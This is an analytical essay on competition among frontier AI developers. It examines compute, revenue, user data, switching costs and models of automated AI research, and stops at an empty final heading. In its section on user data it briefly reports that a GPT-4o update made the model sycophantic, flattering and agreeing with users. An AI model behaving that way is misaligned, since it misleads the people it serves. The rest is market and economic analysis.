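Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, for research and customers combined. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The last column repeats the ECI scores from June 2026.

| Developer | Compute (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
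| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 161.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 155.1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 161.0 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 154.6 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 148.9 |

No developer was far ahead of the rest in computing power, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, may well have had more than OpenAI. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much as OpenAI, and xAI had about a third. OpenAI's total had grown 17-fold in two years.

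Frontier developers use only part of the world's AI chips. In its May study, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that all five developers together probably used less than half. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but it put roughly half of its AI computing power into its cloud business and shared the rest between DeepMind and products such as recommendation systems. Google's models have held the ECI lead only briefly, which suggests that owning chips is not enough to dominate AI.

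Anthropic has been closing the gap with OpenAI in spending on compute. In both 2024 and 2025, its cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. It spent about $18 billion on compute in the first three quarters of 2026, and even if fourth-quarter spending only matches the third, the year's total will be around $28 billion, or 57% of OpenAI's planned $50 billion. This trend is hard to reconcile with a market where the largest spender keeps extending its lead.

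### Has more compute bought a lasting lead?

In the table, model quality rises with compute, except that Anthropic outscored Google with less. Five companies are too few to prove much, and quality may partly determine compute, since a good model attracts customers and a developer needs chips to serve them. Still, none of the companies near the top had as little as a tenth of the leader's compute.

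Anthropic is the best evidence that a developer can take the lead with less compute and money than its competitors. In January 2026, DIGITIMES reported the company's claim that it had matched the leading models with significantly less of both. Five months later, its Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the ECI. Anthropic had spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of the year, while OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 averages more than $12 billion a quarter.

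OpenAI has also found that a larger model can disappoint. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You says OpenAI probably thought that GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 had learned to predict text better than OpenAI's later o3, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, against 137 for GPT-4.5. The later model scored higher because of reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of this stage, as Kaplan points out.

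OpenAI's o3 shows that a developer can gain more by changing how it uses its chips than by making the same kind of model larger, though compute still matters because reinforcement learning needs a great deal of it too. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds a similar pattern in the ECI record. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, OpenAI led because it found the method first, and Anthropic caught up once it made the method work at scale.

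According to 机器之心, Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the growth in models' abilities over the past few years. Kaplan thinks that if AI research keeps becoming more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Both views can be true because the importance of compute has shifted from building any one model to discovering how to build it.

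The disclosure covers most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so there may be exceptions. A commenter on backslashN's Shortform (2026) notes that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the best models may still depend on large training runs.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, while better model designs and training settings cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, halving about every 13 months. That is slower than the halving every eight months that Goldstein and Salib cite, but the experiments were tiny by frontier standards and left out reinforcement learning.

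Small experiments may miss some of the most valuable improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In a hypothetical example, a design saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes training four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer with few chips might test such a method, see almost no benefit and drop it. Better algorithms can therefore give an advantage to the developers with the most compute, even when those algorithms reduce the compute each model needs.

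### Limits on capital, power and chips

tmychow's *The Intelligence Consolidation* argues that if more compute keeps producing better models, only a few labs will be able to afford the next model. It starts from a training cost of $63 million for GPT-4 and extends the trend to a run of about $19 billion in 2028, in a data centre costing between $152 billion and $304 billion. Building the data centre at the lower figure would use up all of Microsoft's cash and a full year of its free cash flow. Rising plant costs led chip foundries to consolidate in the same way.

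If most of Anthropic's training runs stayed below 10^26 operations, training runs have not grown as this forecast assumed. Costs have still risen. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed itself to spending $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had warned in January that investing too much in compute too early could leave a company with fixed costs it cannot sustain. If demand grew more slowly than expected, commitments of this size could cause a leading developer to fail. The market would then lose a competitor through bad luck or bad judgement, whether or not one firm could serve it more cheaply than several.

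In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Campbell Hutcheson concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to adding computing power. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has forecast a low double-digit number for 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts would take roughly $380 billion of construction and equipment, most of which OpenAI's cloud suppliers would have to raise. Those suppliers' finances are also stretched. In June, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter, the investment of five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations.

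AI companies are shorter of chips and data centres than of money. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. The shortage also raises prices. Anthropic's filing shows that about $5 billion of its third-quarter compute came from short-term commitments, priced well above its multi-year contracts.

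Rising costs don't make AI less of a natural monopoly in the way they do for the full ping-pong factory. That would require a second developer to find compute that the first could not, but the two buy from many of the same suppliers, and a merged company would have the contracts of both. The shortage does protect competitors, because no developer can quickly take over all of its rivals' customers when it has nowhere to run the extra requests.

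Developers can still expand by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the total at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that continued quadrupling would then require worldwide AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

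Once that point comes, one leading developer could grow faster than the supply of chips only by taking share from another. The company that earned the most from each chip could outbid its rivals for new data centres, leaving them fewer chips for research and customers. Something like this has already begun at the edge of the leading group, where xAI has agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

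## Do users, data and revenue keep a leader ahead?

A developer with more customers than its rivals might improve its models faster. Its users produce training data, get used to its product and find it hard to leave, and pay for the next round of chips and research. Each of these could create a loop in which more users or revenue improve the product, which then brings in more users or revenue. OpenAI began 2025 with far more users and revenue than Anthropic and fell behind it in revenue within two years, so these loops have not been strong enough to protect an early leader, though the revenue loop may matter more in future.

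### When does user data give a lasting advantage?

The data loop starts when a developer saves what people ask, how the model responds and what people do next, such as rephrasing the question or clicking thumbs-down. The developer selects the useful records and trains the next model on them. If that model is noticeably better as a result, it attracts more users, who produce more data.

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright call this data-enabled learning. In a 2023 article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, they modelled competition between two firms whose products improve as they serve more customers. In a simplified version, a customer values firm i's product at:

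**vᵢ = sᵢ + f(Nᵢ)**

Here sᵢ is the product's quality without any user data, Nᵢ is the number of customers the firm has learned from, and f is the learning curve. The larger firm's advantage from data is f(N₁) − f(N₂), which depends on how soon the curve flattens.

Suppose that data from N users adds V × N/(N + K) to a product's value, so that the most data can add is V and the first K users provide half of that. One firm has 900 million users and the other has 100 million. If K is 1 million, both get nearly all of V, and the larger firm's advantage is under 1% of V. If K is 500 million, the advantage is 48% of V. In a 2020 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Hagiu and Wright contrasted smart thermostats, which need only days to learn a household's habits, with driver-assistance systems, which keep improving as they encounter rarer road conditions.

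The advantage also disappears if a competitor can get equivalent data in another way, such as buying it or paying people to produce it. Customers who expect one firm to win may choose it for its future improvements, even while its product is worse.

Hagiu and Wright distinguish two kinds of learning from customer data. With learning across users, one customer's data improves the product for everyone, which can attract new customers. With learning within a user, a customer's data improves the product only for that customer, who then becomes reluctant to leave.

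### Can developers do without user data?

Goldstein and Salib think that user data now matters very little to model quality, because developers make so much of their progress with reinforcement learning. In this training, a model practises in virtual environments, which engineers fill with hard problems and software to check the answers. A developer therefore gains more from well-designed problems than from another million users.

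User data can even make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Goldstein and Salib see this as a sign that training too heavily on people's preferences makes a model less useful.

Coding agents are a difficult case for their argument. A coding session contains almost everything a training environment needs: a real task, the starting code, the steps the agent took, and often automatic tests. It can also show whether a professional kept, corrected or threw away the result, which is hard to simulate. A developer with many such sessions could turn them into training tasks and reward the model for work that people keep.

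Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has shown that this can work for small tasks. In September 2025 it described training the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor rewarded it for suggestions that programmers accepted and penalised it for those they rejected. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

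But competitors can find substitutes for much of this material. Public code repositories contain huge numbers of bug reports with their fixes and tests. AI developers can also pay programmers to write new tasks, and their own engineers use coding agents every day.

Privacy rules limit the loop further. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its consumer plans if users allowed it. The change did not apply to its business plans or to companies that connect to its models directly. OpenAI's published policy at the time similarly allowed training on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but excluded business data by default.

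About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so if the 2025 rules still applied, it could not train on most of the work its customers paid for. Some of those customers may also worry about what data a developer stores. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention as one possible reason for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that having a lot of data isn't enough to keep a leader ahead. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, far more than Claude, yet Anthropic took the ECI lead in June.

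User data could become more important as developers train models for jobs that software cannot simulate. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's work by watching video and directing a person's hands. But they question whether that person would be a user, since the developer might have to pay for the help. If it did, a competitor could hire electricians too.

### The cost of leaving

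People may stay with a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. A chatbot that has stored details about someone's job, family and writing style is more useful to that person than an equally good one without them. This is an example of learning within a user. The user can ask the chatbot to write out these details and paste them into a competitor's, but habits and years of saved conversations are harder to move.

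A company that has built a model into its own software can sometimes switch suppliers by changing a name in the code. Usually, its engineers also have to rewrite instructions they tuned to the old model and check that nothing has broken.

A modest switching cost can keep a customer from leaving when the lead changes often. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on a model, a rival's model would save it 5%, and switching takes $20,000 of engineers' time. The switch would pay for itself after four months, but the median time a company held the lead on the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026 was 78 days. A customer that expects its current supplier to catch up within three months is better off waiting. Frequent changes of leader may therefore make customers more loyal to their developers, since they gain less by switching to whichever one is ahead.

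### Customers on OpenRouter and Azure

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence on switching, but it covers businesses and app developers rather than people using chatbots. It uses daily usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection and handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. It also uses records of which models each firm ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, from July 2023 to June 2025.

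Models did not stay popular for long on OpenRouter in 2025. The ten most used models in December handled about 60% of all tokens, and none had existed in February. The leading developer changed as well. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's rose above 40% by midyear, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in late August.

These figures probably exaggerate how easily most customers switch, because OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy and attracts young companies. But even its users showed some loyalty. New versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mostly replaced older versions of Sonnet and took little usage from other developers' models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in usage. Sonnet did so although it cost more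 than twice as much per token sent and, without its reasoning mode, scored 60% on a coding benchmark, compared with Gemini's 73%. Fradkin offers several explanations, including brand, better integration with coding tools, and qualities that benchmarks miss.

Customers respond only moderately to price even when the product is nearly identical. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host with a 10% lower price gets about 11% more use. If customers moved freely to the cheapest supplier, the effect would be many times larger. Some customers may be paying for speed or reliability that the estimate does not fully capture.

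The Azure records also provide evidence on multihoming, the use of several competing suppliers at once. The share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% two years later. Yet at most of those firms, a single model accounted for over 90% of usage. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mostly experimenting with other models rather than relying on several for different tasks.

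This finding is weaker evidence of loyalty to a developer than it may seem. OpenAI made almost all the widely used models on Azure in that period, so a firm with two models may have been moving from an old OpenAI model to a new one. A firm that used OpenAI's models on Azure and Anthropic's on Amazon's cloud would not count as using both.

Individual tasks are closer to tipping than the market as a whole. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. On OpenRouter, the index was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, about what two or three equal firms would produce. It was close to 8,000 for translation, but much lower for all tasks together because different models led in different tasks.

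Being first to do a task well may bring lasting customers. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, found that the earliest users of some models on OpenRouter stayed far longer than later users. (The study comes from OpenRouter and one of its investors.) They think these early users had found the first model that fitted their needs and had little reason to look again. If they are right, the leading developer gains loyal customers each time its models become good enough for a new kind of work, but it stops gaining new ones this way if it loses the lead.

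ChatGPT's lead among consumers has been shrinking, but slowly. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, estimated that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot sites fell from almost nine-tenths at the start of 2025 to about two-thirds a year later, with Google's Gemini gaining most of the difference. These figures exclude phone apps. ChatGPT was still gaining users over the period, so its share fell mainly because rivals grew faster.

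### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

At the end of 2024, Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024. This implies revenue of about $200 million in that earlier quarter. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2024 was reportedly around $3.7 billion.

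| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $0.2 billion in the last quarter | about $3.7 billion in the year |
| 2025 | about $4.6 billion | more than $13 billion (expected) |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Annualised, October 2026 | $81 billion | about $50 billion |

The last row shows run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a year. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026). Because Anthropic is growing so fast, its run rate is far above its revenue for the past year. At the end of 2025, its run rate had passed $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was about half that, according to Bloomberg figures cited in 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese news report.

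The two companies also count sales through partners differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. OpenAI's investors asked for a figure closer to Anthropic's method, and that calculation put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion instead of $50 billion.

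Anthropic's lead is therefore smaller than it appears in the table. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by the same 40% gives $14 billion, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion. This conversion is rough, and 董 reports that investors who tried to put the companies on the same basis decided they had too little information to do it accurately.

Anthropic's growth is hard to reconcile with a strong first-mover advantage. Epoch AI compared Anthropic and OpenAI from the point at which each reached $1 billion in annualised revenue. After that, Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year and OpenAI's grew 3.4-fold. Comparing them from the same size removes the advantage that smaller companies usually have in percentage growth. But Anthropic reached $1 billion later, when more businesses were ready to buy AI.

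Much of that growth came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for programmers. Its annualised revenue reached $1 billion within six months and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic achieved this even though OpenAI had hundreds of millions of chatbot users. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year.

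### Has a new loop started?

Now that Anthropic is ahead in revenue, the same loops could work in its favour. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending roughly nine times as much, even counting those who had left or cut back. Anthropic's total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so most of the growth probably came from existing customers. But their spending could have risen just as fast if they were also buying more from OpenAI.

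Anthropic's growth slowed soon after it took the lead. Revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but only 47% between the second and third. In dollars, the increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to the quality of Anthropic's models, saying that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Seasonal demand may also have contributed. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a sharp rise in October.

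If Mowshowitz is right, revenue follows model quality within months, and a leader could lose its income soon after its technical lead. However, Anthropic's customers stayed through a bad quarter, and its revenue kept rising by billions of dollars. Some combination of loyalty and a fast-growing market gave it time to improve its models.

How far a revenue advantage grows depends on how much better a model gets with extra research, and on how much more customers then buy. Suppose that 1% more revenue pays for 1% more research, that improving quality by 1% takes β% more research, and that a product 1% better than its rivals earns ε% more revenue. If ε is smaller than β, an initial advantage grows to:

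**final advantage = initial advantage × 1/(1 − ε/β)**

If β is 10, which is roughly what the power law for compute implies, and ε is 5, a 10% revenue advantage grows to 20% and stops there. If ε is larger than β, the advantage keeps growing and the market tips to the leader.

Nobody has measured ε directly. In Demirer and colleagues' data, a model that scored one point higher on the Artificial Analysis index charged 3% to 5% more, depending on which other differences they took into account. At a score of 50, one point is 2%, so a 1% better score goes with a price about 2% higher. If price were the only effect, a 10% revenue advantage would grow to 12.5%. But a better model also sells more, and a slightly more reliable coding agent may win a customer's entire budget, so ε could be several times higher, especially for long tasks.

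Companies can use investors' money to fund research that their revenue doesn't cover. Goldstein and Salib cite reports that in February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion. OpenAI also had more revenue, yet Anthropic soon passed it. Mowshowitz reports that by October Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total, while its revenue since the start of 2025 came to about $38 billion. But investors may be less willing to support a company whose sales are falling behind, which would make a revenue lead more valuable.

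The revenue loop can also run backwards. Anthropic must pay $451.6 billion of its spending commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its October revenue run rate. Many of its customers can leave or cut back with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, but in June its contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than it earned that quarter. If a rival's better model drew those customers away, Anthropic would still have to pay for the compute, and would have to raise more capital or cut the research it needed to win them back.

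## Could AI that does AI research make a small lead permanent?

A revenue lead takes time to become a technical lead, because people still have to do much of the research that the money pays for. AI that does AI research could shorten that delay, since a better model would also be a better researcher. In economic models of this feedback loop, a lead of a few months could turn into a huge gap in capability within a year. But automated research alone would probably not make the gap permanent. If two labs differ only in when they started, the second reaches every stage the same number of months after the first, and it catches up when progress slows.

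### How AI could speed up its own improvement

In this debate, a developer's software means everything apart from chips that makes its AI better, including training methods, data and the tools built around a model. If AI systems could do all the work of the people who improve this software, each improvement would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would find the next improvement sooner. If progress kept accelerating this way without more chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

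The loop can also slow down, because the easiest improvements come first. The research organisation Forethought illustrates both outcomes in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), starting with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that needs 18, those doublings take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need only 3 papers and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If the second pattern continued, progress would become infinite after eight months, so in reality a physical limit or something else would have to stop it.

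Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the same contest into an equation. Let S be the level of software. It doubles whenever an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. With a fixed number of chips and fully automated research:

**growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)**

Here k sets the starting speed. Doubling research labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, while each doubling of S makes ideas harder to find and divides the pace by 2^β. AI labour grows in proportion to S, so each doubling of S has both effects. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

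### Is r above 1?

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2, which they reach by adjusting a measurement from image recognition several times.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Measured gains in the efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Add: efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add: improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Subtract: compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
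| Subtract: no larger scale of hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Subtract: returns get worse before research is fully automated | 1.2 |

Only the first number is a direct measurement, and Forethought gives its range as 0.8 to 2.4. The second step doubles r, a compromise between machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Changing that multiplier alone to 1.7 gives a final r of 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold. Davidson and Houlden allow for values from 0.4 to 3.6 and think acceleration is about 60% likely. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the likelihood at about 50%.

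Progress could be very fast even if r is low, because automating research would speed it up immediately, before any feedback. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Surveys and a simple economic model suggested that this would make software progress 10 to 28 times as fast. They chose a more cautious median of 8 times, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy gains. At that speed, software that had been doubling every three months would double every 11 days.

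At Davidson and Houlden's median values of 0.3 for λ and 0.25 for β, the feedback is weak, with each doubling taking about 97% as long as the one before. They also assume a ceiling on how good software can get with a given amount of compute, and they lower r steadily as software approaches it. At the medians, r falls below 1 after about seven doublings, less than three months after full automation. Most of the extra speed therefore comes from the initial jump.

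Running the equation forward from these medians gives 26 doublings in the first year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals a little over three years of progress at the recent pace. Across thousands of combinations of values, they find a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress.

The paper presents its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, with little confidence in the exact numbers. The model holds the number of chips constant, which makes its forecast too slow because developers would keep buying more. It also leaves out pauses for safety checks or legal advice, which would slow progress down. The height of the model's ceiling is mostly guesswork.

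### Two labs, three months apart

Suppose two labs are identical except that one is three months behind. If their software becomes twice as good every 12 months, the leader's software is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as good as the follower's. If it becomes twice as good every month, the same three-month lag makes the leader's software 2^3, or 8, times as good.

The table uses Davidson and Houlden's median values for both labs, with the follower automating its research three months after the leader. It counts software doublings from the level at which full automation begins.

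| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's advantage in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 times |
| 3 | 8.8 | 0 | about 450 times |
| 6 | 17.3 | 8.8 | about 360 times |
| 12 | 26.0 | 22.8 | about 9 times |
| 18 | 29.3 | 28.0 | about 2.5 times |

A 450-fold advantage in S may be less decisive than it sounds, because capability rises much more slowly than S. At its widest, the gap equals a little over a year of recent AI progress, or about 16 points on the ECI. That is still twice the largest lead OpenAI has held since early 2024. The leader then slows as it nears the ceiling while the follower is still improving fast, and within a year and a half the gap is almost back to its starting size.

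A higher ceiling or a larger r would widen the gap and keep it open longer. The gap would still close eventually, as long as both labs faced the same ceiling and the follower was free to continue.

### What would make the gap last

The simplest way for a leader to lengthen its lead in months is to have more compute. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers and experiments, which makes progress about 1.5 times as fast at Davidson and Houlden's medians. OpenAI had roughly 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, enough to progress 26% faster. A leader with that advantage would make as much progress in 12 months as its follower made in 15, so a three-month lead would grow to six months. If the follower had the extra chips instead, it would overtake the leader after about 15 months.

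Compute would also matter at the ceiling, where both labs have equally good software and the one with more chips runs more of it. Such a lead could be permanent, but it would come from owning more chips rather than from having automated research first.

Secrecy doesn't make the lead permanent in the example, where the follower catches up even though the two labs never learn anything from each other. In practice followers copy a good deal, so a leader that kept its methods secret would mainly keep its lead for longer.

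The leader could still use the time when it is far ahead, which lasts most of a year in the table, to win customers, sign contracts for chips or gain political power that would outlast the technical gap. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company if it is large enough for the front-runner to pull very far ahead.

A company would find it harder to go on alone after that. Davidson and colleagues describe two further loops, in which AI designs better chips and robots build more chip factories. They put the chance of acceleration at 65% for the chip-design loop and 80% for the factory loop, both higher than for the software loop, but these loops are slower. The chip-design loop would depend on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and the factory loop would also depend on mining, construction and energy. In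 one of their scenarios, the software explosion ends after roughly a thousandfold improvement and the slower loops take over. A follower a few months behind would then have plenty of time to catch up in software before the next burst of progress.

### How much research AI was doing in 2026

AI now writes most of the code at one leading lab and does a growing part of its research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 employees on research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

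Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the gain. Lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The new work also includes tasks that nobody would have done before, such as fixing old bugs. These are useful but don't necessarily bring the next model closer.

The results on well-defined research tasks are more striking. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. In another project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in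 about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

People still seem to be better than AI at choosing what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and had models propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The second result matters more for full automation, because a lab could hand over its research only if the AI could also match its researchers when they choose well.

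OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents is growing faster than any of these measures. Epoch AI found that it had recently been doubling about once a month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace cannot last long.

If spending doubled every month for three months, it would be eight times higher, but progress would speed up by much less. Some of the money pays for failed attempts, duplicated work or projects of little value. Even useful labour has diminishing returns, since many researchers share the same chips and some of their work overlaps. With λ at 0.3, eight times as much research labour of every kind would make progress only 1.9 times as fast. By the same reasoning, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported would make progress about 1.5 times as fast if it worked like extra staff, or twice as fast if it worked like faster thinking.

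Faster progress would be better evidence, but it is hard to attribute to automation. The ECI began rising faster in September 2024, when Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so reasoning models are a better explanation. Anthropic also notes that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. Spending on compute has grown three- or fourfold a year over the same period, which could account for some of the acceleration. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing very fast since roughly the summer. Those months are the place to look for any early effects of automated research.

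### What could slow the loop down

Experiments need chips, which the many AI researchers would have to share. The equation lets extra labour make up for scarce chips without limit, an assumption that Davidson and Houlden call important. Suppose instead that research output is 2/(1/L + 1/C), where L is labour, C is compute for experiments and both start at 1. With C fixed, even infinite labour could only double output. At their medians, that would raise the pace of progress by about 50% but would not cause an explosion.

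Forethought replies that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop them early and find bugs before wasting a run. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But small experiments can miss methods that help mainly in large runs. The answer probably depends most on this objection. If it is right, the lab with the most chips keeps an advantage, but the gap between labs never grows as it does in the table.

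Another worry is that ideas will run out. The estimate of r already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and r above 1 would not be unusual for a technology. Forethought puts it at about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. The distance to the ceiling matters more. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person learns with the equivalent of 10^24 operations by the age of 30, and they assume that AI able to replace AI researchers would take 10^28 to train. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain before AI even learns as efficiently as people do. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26. If AI at that scale could automate research, the remaining gap would be under a hundredfold, and the leader would reach the ceiling sooner.

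Any step that AI cannot do will hold back the rest. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it makes that share. Even if AI did 80% of the work instantly, the whole process would be only 5 times as fast. At 95% it would be 20 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

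Amdahl's law is a better argument about AI research now than later, because full automation would by definition remove the human bottleneck. The law also implies that automating the last few per cent of research adds the most speed. A lab that had automated 99% of its research could be moving five times as fast as one at 95%, even though the difference between their models might be small.

Training a new leading model also takes time, about three months. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models stronger. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulations, the results barely changed. Improvements made after the main training run take even less time.

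Finally, when a leader sells access to its best model, rivals can often use it for their own AI research. Suppose a leader is eight times ahead in software, but its follower can use the same model on the same number of chips. The two then have equal research labour, and the follower has easier improvements left to find. With β at 0.25, the follower would progress about 1.7 times as fast as the leader. A leader can avoid this by keeping its strongest models to itself, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models in November 2026. But those companies need revenue to pay for their chips, so holding a model back for long would be expensive.

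### What a 60- to 90-day wait would do

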